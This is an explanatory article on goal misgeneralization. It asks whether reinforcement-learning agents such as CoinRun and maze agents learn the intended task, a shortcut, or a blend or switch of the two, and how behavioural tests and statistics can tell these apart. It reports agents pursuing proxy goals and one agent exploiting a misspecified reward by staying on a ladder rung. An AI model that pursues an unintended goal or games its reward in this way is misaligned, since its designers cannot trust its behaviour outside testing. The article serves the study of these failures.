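# Whether trained reinforcement-learning agents learn the intended task or a mixture of it and a shortcut

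## Intended tasks, shortcuts and mixtures of the two

CoinRun is a platform video game used to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level and a single coin at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. Only collecting the coin earns reward. A program that collects it on nearly every attempt may have learned to reach the coin, or it may have learned to go right, which works because the coin is always there. It may also have learned some of each, so that both the coin's position and a tendency to go right affect what it does. Its training score is the same in all three cases, and the difference shows only when someone moves the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*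 (2022), and their program generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

An agent is a program that acts. At each step it receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, such as a jump. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is a number. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, states the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. A policy is a function that maps observations to probabilities over actions, here a neural network with adjustable numbers called parameters. Many agents also have a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come; the part that chooses actions is then called the actor. Policy-gradient training runs the agent, compares the return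 that followed each action with the critic's estimate, and adjusts the parameters to make actions more probable if their return was above the estimate and less probable if it was below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between collecting a batch of play and making several passes of adjustments over it. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example a fifth, in one round.

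In a CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end, each step to the right brings the character closer to both the coin and the end of the level. When the character touches the coin, the update makes those steps more probable, given the pixels on screen at the time. The update does not record whether the steps were good because they led to the coin or because they led right. The reward affects the network only through such changes to its parameters, so the trained network need not contain anything that corresponds to "coin".

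### What counts as a shortcut, and what counts as a mixture

The intended task is what the designer wants the agent to do, such as reaching the coin wherever it is. A shortcut is a rule or goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended task in training but differs from it elsewhere. Papers on game-playing agents usually call shortcuts proxy goals, and papers on language models usually call them spurious cues or spurious correlations. A shortcut can be a destination, such as the top right corner of a maze, or just a reaction to something on the screen.

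A mixture is a single trained agent whose behaviour or internals depend on both the intended task and a shortcut. If a team trains ten agents, and six always go to the coin while four always go right, their average behaviour looks like a mixture, but none of the agents is one. An agent that heads for the coin and sometimes falls into a pit isn't a mixture either, because it has one goal and imperfect skill. The definition includes internals because parts of an agent can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic of their CoinRun agent had learned different shortcuts, and a description of the agent's movements alone would have missed the critic's.

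To find out whether an agent has learned the intended task, a shortcut or a mixture of the two, a tester needs distinguishing situations, in which the task and the shortcut require different actions. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation because an agent can run past the coin to the end of the level. A level with the coin at the end doesn't work because getting the coin and running to the end require the same actions.

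### Why training reward leaves the choice open

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this into a theorem. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training in such a level never gives a signal against following the shortcut well. Now let α be the share of training levels that do distinguish the two goals, scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. (Real training has finite time and computing power, so ε is rarely zero.)

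A policy that follows the shortcut everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, so it counts as a success if α ≤ ε. For example, if one level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that ignores the true goal loses at most 0.01 of average return, which is within a tolerance of 0.02.

The loss of return after training can be much larger. Suppose that a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and that a policy can pursue the shortcut optimally in each of them and still fall more than C short of the best return. By the theorem, some policy then passes training, pursues the shortcut optimally in deployment, and falls short of the best average return there by more than βC. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, a policy that looked nearly perfect in training loses more than 0.45 in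 deployment.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that does the intended task in half of the distinguishing levels and follows the shortcut in the other half loses at most α/2, so it is harder to detect in training than an agent that always follows the shortcut. If α is zero, as in CoinRun with the coin always at the end, an agent can combine the two in any proportion and still be optimal in training.

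The theorem shows that a shortcut policy can survive training, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which policy training will produce. That depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended task when the proxy relies on features that are simpler for the network, or when it is denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often during play. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, policies are more likely to learn the goals that correlate more consistently with reward. This rule does not predict which goal an agent will learn in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training.

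Biases of this kind are hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way), so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. Both teams used PPO on images of mazes, and in neither case did the reward determine which feature should matter. The two experiments used different mazes and objects, so their results don't contradict each other, but anyone who had concluded from the first that colour generally matters more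 to networks would have mispredicted the second.

### Goal misgeneralization and two failures that resemble it

An agent that does badly in a new situation may have learned the wrong goal, may have lost its competence there, or may be doing exactly what a faulty reward trained it to do. These problems need different remedies, and it can be hard to tell which one is present from a low score or an odd video.

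Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in situations unlike those in training but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an example that arose by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same space visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the anti-expert and collected negative reward.

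An agent that loses competence stops doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the start and the goal are always in the same squares. A policy can solve that grid by memorising one path, but if someone then moves the start, it behaves randomly on squares it never learned. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, they compared two explanations of a recorded path: that the agent was aiming for some square, or that it was following a fixed rule without any aim. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for the policy that had memorised its path. It was also 0.9999 for a policy that found the goal anywhere, so the comparison detects whether a policy has an aim, but the reward is needed to show whether that aim is the right one.

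A reward is misspecified when it favors something other than what the designer wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the character must cross a ladder to get a key. Researchers had trained the agent on a learned reward function that gave reward in positions from which real reward was likely to follow. The top rung of the ladder was such a position, and the agent could return to it repeatedly, so it stayed there indefinitely. One way to distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization is to check the training reward in the situation where the agent misbehaves. The agent on the ladder scores highly, while the agent that follows the anti-expert scores badly, as Langosco and colleagues note of goal misgeneralization in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out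 that the two faults can also occur together, since a designer may specify the reward imperfectly and the agent may then also generalize badly from it.

Mixtures are hard to classify under this scheme. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires goal-directed behaviour and low reward in the new environment, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it never specifies what counts as low. The definition works well for an agent that always takes the coin or always runs past it, but an agent that takes the coin in half of the levels may or may not qualify, depending on the threshold chosen. The grid experiment has a related limit. Each candidate goal was a single square, so no candidate described an agent drawn partly to the goal and partly to its old location.

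### Why a single pass or fail misdescribes a mixed agent

A CoinRun agent might take the coin if it lies within a few steps of the agent's usual route to the right, and otherwise run to the end of the level. A tester who places coins close to that route will see the agent collect nearly all of them and conclude that it learned the intended task. Another tester, who hides the coins in side passages, will conclude that it learned to go right. A third, who scatters the coins at random, might find that it collects 60% of them. All three measurements are correct, but the scores depend on the choice of levels as much as on the agent. An agent that weighs the coin against the rightward direction at every step could also collect 60%, yet behave differently in almost any particular level. Testers therefore can't tell from the score whether both influences enter every decision (a blend) or the situation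 determines which one governs (a switch).

Something similar happens in language models that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. In one version, they put an irrelevant line of metadata in front of every factual question. When they later put the same line in front of school mathematics problems, the model's web search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the line, while its accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. The model still solved most of the problems, but the irrelevant line affected some of its tool calls, so testing only its answers or only its response to the line would give an incomplete description of its behavior.

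The answer also affects what developers need to do next. If an agent has learned only the shortcut, they have to teach it the intended task. If it has learned both, further training might strengthen the intended task, or it might only change when the shortcut appears. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that when a model approximates several policies that apply under different conditions, training can change which one it expresses without changing the policies themselves. The demonstration is deliberately artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Ngo and colleagues also allow that a policy may learn several goals, some intended and some not, which interact to determine its behavior in new situations. Such an agent could pass all of its developers' tests and still follow the shortcut in a situation they didn't test.

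Four kinds of evidence can reveal a mixture. Behavioural tests record what the agent does in situations where the intended task and the shortcut lead to different actions. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the observation, such as the coin or the wall behind it, contributed to the network's output. Probes are small models that researchers train to predict a given fact, such as where the coin is, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between observation and action). Activation interventions change those numbers while the network runs, to test whether its behaviour changes.

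## Forms a mixture can take and how to estimate one from choices

A tester can collect an agent's choices just by watching it act, but turning them into a claim such as "this agent gives the intended task 70% of the weight" takes more care. The 70% has meaning only within a model of how the intended task and the shortcut combine to influence choices, and quite different models can predict the same choices.

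All of these models start from action values. Q_task(s, a) is the return an agent could expect from taking action a in situation s and then pursuing the intended task. Q_shortcut(s, a) is the return it could expect if the reward were for following the shortcut instead. In a CoinRun level with the coin behind the agent, Q_task is higher for going left and Q_shortcut is higher for going right.

### Blends, switches and divided agents

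In a blend, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two values:

Q(s, a) = w Q_task(s, a) + (1 − w) Q_shortcut(s, a)

The mixing weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in every situation. The agent need not take the action with the higher value every time. Under the logistic choice rule, a common assumption, an agent choosing between left and right goes left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b [Q(left) − Q(right)]))

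where b measures how sharply the agent chooses. At b = 0 it picks at random, and as b grows it takes the higher-valued action almost every time.

A switch replaces the constant w with a gate g(s). The agent acts on Q_task alone where g(s) = 1 and on Q_shortcut alone where g(s) = 0. The gate can depend on anything the agent observes, such as whether the coin is on the screen.

Suppose a maze agent reaches a fork where the intended task favours left by 2 (Q_task is 2 higher for left than for right) and the shortcut favours right by 2. A blend with w = 0.7 puts left ahead by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, so with b = 1 the agent goes left with probability 0.69. Suppose a switch has a gate that selects the task in 69% of mazes, and always takes the action that the selected rule favours. Over many mazes of this kind it also goes left 69% of the time, but in any one maze its probability of going left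 is 0 or 1. A tester could tell the two agents apart by running each twenty times through the same maze. The blend would go left about fourteen times, and the switch would go left every time or never.

Repeated visits to the same fork don't always distinguish a switch from a blend. If the gate selects the task at random, independently on each visit, with probability 0.69, the agent's choices at this fork have the same distribution as those of the blend with b = 1. Conversely, a blend with b = 10 goes left on more than 999 visits in 1,000, so consistent choices don't prove that there is a switch. In such cases the tester has to change the strength of one influence and see how the choices respond. If the task's preference for left rises from 2 to 4, the blend with b = 1 has a weighted preference of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 and goes left with probability 0.90, while the random switch still goes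 left with probability 0.69.

One part of an agent can also learn the intended task while another learns the shortcut. Langosco and colleagues put their CoinRun agent in levels where it could pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, so an actor that agreed with the critic would have stayed there. The actor went through the wall and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. Both parts had learned shortcuts here, but an agent could similarly have a critic that values the coin and an actor that just goes right. Because only the actor chooses actions, no analysis of that agent's choices would find the intended task.

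A model fitted to the agent's choices also wouldn't detect task information that the network encodes but doesn't use. For example, the coin's position might be readable from the activations even though the action probabilities don't depend on it. The fitted model would then return w = 0, which correctly describes the behaviour, but only a probe would reveal the unused information.

Pooling the choices of several agents can make each agent look like a blend. If 69 of 100 separately trained agents always go left at the fork and the other 31 always go right, a logistic model with b fixed at 1 would fit their pooled choices with w = 0.7. Fitting each agent separately and reporting the spread of the estimates along with their mean avoids this problem.

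### Why training choices leave the weight undetermined

The fork is a distinguishing situation, and training may contain few of those or none. Let A_task be the amount by which the task favours left, Q_task(left) − Q_task(right), and define A_shortcut in the same way. For a blend with the logistic rule, the log-odds of going left, log[P(left) / P(right)], are

b (w A_task + (1 − w) A_shortcut)

If the two preferences are equal in every training situation, so that A_task = A_shortcut = A, this becomes b (wA + A − wA) = bA, and the weight w cancels. In each training situation, an agent that follows only the task, an agent that follows only the shortcut and every blend between them all go left with the same probability. A tester therefore can't tell them apart from recordings of training play, and more recordings only give a better estimate of b.

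This can also happen when the preferences are unequal. If the shortcut's preference is always half as strong as the task's, the log-odds are b × (1 + w)/2 × A_task. A pure task-follower with b = 1 and a pure shortcut-follower with b = 2 then make each choice with the same probability.

Adding a single distinguishing situation isn't enough either. The log-odds of 0.8 at the fork fit both a blend with w = 0.7 and b = 1 and an agent with w = 1 and b = 0.4, which has learned only the intended task but chooses less sharply. To tell these agents apart, the tester needs situations in which the two preferences vary independently. The table gives the probability of going left for four agents that all average 69% at the original fork.

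| Agent | Task favours left by 2, shortcut right by 2 | Both favour left by 2 | Task favours left by 4, shortcut right by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend, w = 0.7, b = 1 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Task only, b = 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Switch with a random gate | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Switch with a gate fixed by the maze | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

A logistic regression can estimate the weight w in a blend. The tester records choices in many situations and enters A_task and A_shortcut as predictors. By the formula for the log-odds, the coefficient on A_task estimates bw and the coefficient on A_shortcut estimates b(1 − w), so their sum estimates b and the task's share of the sum estimates w. For the blend in the table, the log-odds are 2 where both rules favour left by 2, so the coefficients add up to 1. The log-odds at the fork are 0.8, so the coefficients differ by 0.4. They are therefore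 0.7 and 0.3, which gives w = 0.7. With 100 visits to each of these two places, the standard error of w would be about 0.06, which is small enough to rule out an even split or a pure task-follower but too large to distinguish a weight of 0.7 from one of 0.6.

This calculation assumes the tester knows A_task and A_shortcut. For a trained network, testers usually have to use stand-ins, such as distances in a maze or preference scores for the objects in it, and the estimate then depends on their units. If the tester's figures for the shortcut are half the correct size, its coefficient doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the estimated w falls from 0.7 to 0.54, although the agent hasn't changed. Two agents' weights are therefore comparable only if the testers measured the preferences on the same scale for both.

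Both problems also occur in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to the distinction Amin and Singh drew in 2016 between representational and experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward function, such as multiplying it by a positive constant, do not alter how policies compare with each other. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour elsewhere. Moving the coin to the middle of a CoinRun level can resolve the experimental kind but not the representational kind, because an agent that always maximises its return acts the same way whether the coin is worth 10 points or 20.

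### Fitting a blend to rats and a switch to people

Psychologists and neuroscientists have fitted models of this sort to animals and people for years. Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, fitted a blend to the choices of 22 rats over 322 sessions. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a port, which released one of three odours. One odour meant that only the left well would give sugar water, another that only the right well would, and the third that either would. At any time, one well gave a better reward, which either came sooner or was two drops instead of one. The experimenters switched the better well without warning about every 70 trials. If the rat chose a well that the odour allowed, the size and delay of the reward depended only on the side.

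A learner can represent this task in more than one way. In the four-state model, free-choice trials and correct forced-choice trials share one value for the left well and one for the right (the other two states are the two kinds of wrong forced choice). A quick reward on the left after the "left" odour therefore also raises the value of going left on the next free choice. This is how the experimenters built the task. In the six-state model, the rat keeps a separate value for each pairing of odour and side, so it learns nothing about free choices from forced ones. Song and colleagues also fitted a hybrid-value model, which is a blend of the two:

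V(s) = w4 V4(s) + (1 − w4) V6(s)

A logistic rule then turns the difference between the values for left and right into the probability of each choice, with extra terms for a bias to one side, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and occasional random choices. The remaining candidate, a hybrid-learning model, has six states but lets a reward after one odour change the value for another odour at a separate rate.

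Song and colleagues compared the models by an information criterion that rewards accurate prediction and penalises flexibility; lower scores are better. The six-state model scored 1,211 below the four-state model (standard error 78). The hybrid-value model was the best of the four, but scored only 134 below the six-state model (standard error 24). The hybrid-learning model scored 53 below the six-state model. The 95% interval for the group's mean w4 was 0.05 to 0.28, and only one rat had a weight above 0.5. A simpler analysis gave a consistent result, as rewarded forced choices after a mistaken free choice did not make the next free choice more accurate.

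For most of the rats, the hybrid models predicted choices no better than the six-state model did, and only a subset showed signs of generalization. So the group mean partly reflects differences between animals, as with the 100 agents at the fork, and doesn't show that a typical rat is a blend with a small share of the four-state model. Song and colleagues could see this because they also estimated a weight for each rat.

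They also simulated how w4 affected reward. Raising it from 0 to 1 made learning much faster after each change of block, but added only about 0.05 drops of sugar water per trial. The rats therefore had little incentive to learn the structure the experimenters intended, much as an agent in training has little incentive to drop a shortcut that barely reduces its reward.

Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, instead fitted hybrid models that switch between two strategies. Thirty-six people moved a robotic handle through 25 mazes, ten times each. Half could see the obstacles, and the other half could only feel them. The strategies were model-based learning, in which the learner works out what each action leads to and plans ahead, and model-free learning, in which the learner stores a value for each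 action from past reward and doesn't plan. The hybrid models assume that only one strategy generates each step, and the weight is the probability that it was the model-free one. They therefore average the two strategies' action probabilities, whereas the hybrid-value model averages values before the animal chooses.

For people who could see the obstacles, hybrids of the model-based and model-free strategies fit better than either strategy alone. The Bayesian information criterion (again, lower is better) was 89,642 for the model-based strategy, 111,361 for the model-free strategy, 83,075 for a hybrid with a constant weight, and 82,112 for a hybrid whose weight could change from trial to trial. The model-free weight rose with practice. When Zhu and colleagues gave every step its own weight, they found more model-free control in squares that the person had visited often and in squares far from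 the target. A gate that depends on the situation would produce this pattern, but they did not compute the criterion for this model because having one free weight per step makes it so flexible.

Neither study shows whether the mixture is a blend or a switch, because Song and colleagues did not fit a switch, and the hybrids that Zhu and colleagues compared all mix probabilities.

### The two-step task and strategies missing from the list

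Model comparison can only pick the best candidate on the tester's list. The two-step task, a standard way to distinguish model-based from model-free choice, shows what happens when the list is too short.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, gave a version of the task to a recurrent neural network, which carries some of its activations from one step to the next. The agent begins each trial by choosing between two actions. One leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and the other has these probabilities reversed. In each episode of ten trials, one state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to find out which state gives the reward more often.

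Trials are most informative when an action leads to the less likely state and a reward follows. A simple model-free learner repeats the action because it was just rewarded. A model-based learner switches, because the other action is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state. Researchers therefore look at how often the agent repeats its first choice. If the effect of reward on repetition depends on whether the transition was common or rare, they usually conclude that the agent is model-based.

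The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, and its parameters were trained with a model-free actor-critic algorithm. Wang and colleagues then froze the parameters, so any learning within an episode had to happen in the activations. The network's choices had the model-based pattern. The usual interpretation is that model-free training had produced a model-based agent.

Wang and colleagues cautioned that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same pattern, and they suspected that their network worked this way.

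*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) makes this argument and simulates two such strategies. Its "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last trial's outcome and the state where it occurred as a cue, and learns by model-free means which action to take after each cue. It ends up with fixed rules such as "after a reward in X, take the action that usually leads to X". The "latent-state" agent estimates which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed action for each possibility. Both agents behave as if they were planning, though neither is. In the version of the task that Wang and colleagues used, the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so rules like these stayed valid throughout training.

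Akam and colleagues also found that an ordinary model-free agent can look model-based. In a simplified version of the task, its action values at the start of a trial were correlated with what happened later in the trial, which made its repetition of choices appear to depend on the transition. Adding a predictor for whether the agent had chosen the currently better action corrected this error. The reward-as-cue and latent-state agents still look model-based after the correction.

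In the original task, the amount of reward an agent earns doesn't show which strategy it uses. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, the model-free agent earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning brings no gain in this task. The two strategies often make different choices there, so equal reward doesn't imply equal behaviour, whereas it did in the case where w cancelled. In the simplified version, the model-free agent earned a reward on 59.4% of trials and the model-based agent on 64.9%, but strategies that imitate planning also do better there than ordinary model-free learning.

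A situation that distinguishes planning from fixed rules that imitate it has to change something the rules depend on. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so that the action that usually led to X now usually leads to Y. A planner that has learned of the swap changes its action, while an agent that follows the rule "after a reward in X, take this action" makes the wrong choice until it learns a new rule.

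### Testing whether a path has a goal at all

All of these models assume that the tester can name two rules and calculate what each would do. The agents-and-devices test requires less because it checks only whether a recorded path looks as if the system was pursuing a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system an agent if it is best described as optimising a goal, and a device if it is best described as mapping inputs directly to outputs.

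The test calculates how probable the path is under each description. For agents, it averages over a set of possible goals, assuming that the system takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and it also averages over all values of ε. For devices, it averages over tables of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

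P(agent | path) = p_agent(path) / (p_agent(path) + p_device(path))

Langosco and colleagues used this test in their grid experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from lost competence. They generated paths on a 20-by-20 grid to imitate four kinds of policy, without training any networks. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

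| Path | Agent description | Device description | P(agent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that goes to the old location, the gap of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

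The test is much less reliable for an agent with two goals, because each candidate agent has only one. Take a path of 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step and exactly one that is best for a given goal. By the formula of Orseau and colleagues, a path that always takes the best action has a negative log-probability of 3.0 under that goal. If only ten of the steps are best for that goal, because the agent spent the other ten heading for something else, the figure is 26.2. Random movement would give 27.7. A path that competently pursues two goals, one after the other, therefore fits either goal alone almost as badly as a random walk does.

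Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem with a path that headed for one coloured balloon and turned towards another before reaching it. The device description scored 64.5 and the single-goal agent description 92.1 (lower is better), which makes the device about a trillion times more probable. When they allowed the agent to change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description's score improved to 30.3, far better than the device's. Langosco and colleagues state that they did not allow for such changes. Their version of the test could therefore misclassify an agent that switches mid-path between the goal and its old location as one that has lost its competence.

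If the gate stays the same for a whole maze, each path has a single goal, and the test would correctly classify the system as an agent every time. The inferred goal would be the true goal in some mazes and the old location in others, so a tester who reported only the probability of being an agent would miss the switch.

To test for a blend, a tester would have to add another kind of candidate, a reward function that gives some credit for each destination. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition allows such functions, but the tester would again have to estimate w, and would need paths on which the two destinations lie in different directions. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

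## Behavioural tests that separate the task from the shortcut

Training play contains few distinguishing situations or none, so a tester who suspects a mixture has to build them.

### How to build and score a test

The tester first names a candidate shortcut by asking what else was true whenever the agent earned reward. In CoinRun, "keep going right" is an obvious candidate. The tester has to describe the shortcut specifically enough to predict what the agent will do in a level it has never played.

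The next step is to build distinguishing situations. Moving the rewarded object usually creates one, but not always. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese on a 13 by 13 grid where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In training, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Moving it elsewhere makes most of these mazes distinguishing, but in some of them walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can earn any reward. In others, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a mouse that is only heading for the corner collects it anyway. The researchers left the unsolvable mazes in their test set, so even a perfect agent would miss some of the cheese. To show what score to expect, they used agents trained entirely on mazes like those in the test set.

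The tester then sorts every attempt in a CoinRun level with a moved coin into one of three outcomes: the agent takes the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither because it dies or gets stuck. Suppose two agents each take the coin in 50 levels out of 100. If one runs to the end in the other 50, it may have learned a mixture of the task and the shortcut. If the other dies in 45 and reaches the end in 5, its main problem is a lack of skill. The tester also has to decide when to record the outcome, because an agent that has run past the coin to the end may still bump into it later. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a CoinRun level lasts up to 1,000 steps unless the agent dies or gets the coin, which leaves time for this to happen.

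*Goal Misgeneralization* looks for examples in which the agent visibly keeps its skills and scores nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task, even if it is the wrong one. An agent that takes the coin in half of the levels and runs to the end in the rest would not meet that standard for either "get the coin" or "reach the end". When an agent may have learned a mixture, it is therefore better to report the number of levels in which it takes the coin, runs to the end without it, or does neither.

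An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin lies on its path. To find out how often, the tester can have the same agent play the same levels with the coin still in the game but removed from the image. If the agent touches the coin in 40 levels out of 100 when it is invisible and in 55 when it is visible, seeing the coin accounts for the extra 15. Without this baseline, the tester might conclude that the intended task governs 55% of the agent's decisions.

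### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues published the founding demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in 2022. An earlier forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), describes the same project. For CoinRun, they trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test levels, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin but still avoided enemies and obstacles.

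Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ran past the coin too. This second result is slightly weaker evidence because the coin's position wasn't the only change. As Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post, the published agent had learned on an older version of the game whose images differed a little from those in the test.

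The agent trained with the coin always at the end seems to mostly go right but also be weakly drawn to the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agent ran to the end without the coin less often than this baseline predicted. If the coin had no influence on the agent, the two rates should have been equal apart from chance. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made these failures to get the coin much rarer still.

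There are at least three other explanations. One is a difference in how failures are counted. Suppose an agent that can't see the coin touches it in 40 levels out of 100, dies or gets stuck in 10, and reaches the end without it in 50. It fails to get the coin in 60 levels, but only the 50 where it reaches the end count as goal misgeneralization. Comparing that 50 with a baseline of 60 would wrongly suggest that the coin influenced the agent. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stalls in levels like those used in training, but not in levels with moved coins, so their figures don't rule this out.

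Another explanation is skill. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their baseline agent chose randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. They also tested two agents trained further with their company's proprietary method, which compares images from the original levels with images from the new ones and produces two guesses at the reward. Here, the guesses corresponded to going right and getting the coin. One agent maximised the average of the two guesses, and the other maximised the coin guess, which a person had picked.

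| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training, coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| Further training on the average of both guessed rewards | 65.42% |
| Further training on the guessed coin reward | 71.70% |

With 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points between the first two agents is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent got more coins only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck, and so passed more coins on its way. They also show a level in which it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. But their random agent lacks both the standard agent's skill and its sight of the coin, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the gap. Testing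 the standard agent with an invisible coin would have separated the two. One of Langosco's co-authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the two teams used different baselines, so the skill explanation may not apply to the original finding.

The agent in the third row is useful for another reason, which is that its designers made it a mixture on purpose, with equal weight on the coin and on going right. If 55.50% stands for no interest in the coin and 71.70% for full interest, this agent lies 61% of the way along the scale. The standard agent, which Armstrong and colleagues believe ignores the coin entirely, lies 22% of the way along. So the share of coins collected is not a mixing weight, even with a reference agent at each end. (Armstrong and colleagues were presenting their own product and give one score per agent, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the exact percentages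 deserve some caution.)

The third explanation is that seeing the coin changes how the agent plays without making it head for the coin. In training, the coin always appeared beside the end wall, so seeing it might trigger whatever the agent usually did there, such as a jump, and a well-timed jump will sometimes collect a coin overhead. A tester could check this by putting the coin where reaching it requires a detour, such as in a side passage behind the agent, and gradually lengthening the passage. An agent drawn to the coin should take at least a short detour, whereas one that only jumps when it sees the coin should not. Langosco and colleagues don't report such a test for CoinRun, so the comparison with the invisible coin is only weak evidence of a mixture.

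### What the critic valued and what the actor did

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

A small effect is still possible. In the earlier post, jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's estimate through a single attempt and thought it plausible, though not certain, that the estimate responded to the coin. It responded far more strongly to the approaching wall. The 950 images are better evidence than one attempt, but an average over images could still hide a response that occurs only in some surroundings.

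The critic's high estimates at the end of the level make it unclear whether the shortcut is "go right" or "go to the end wall". Both require the same actions in an ordinary level, so moving the coin can't distinguish them. They require different actions in the levels where Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. There, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through all 114 times. With no exceptions in 114 cases, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

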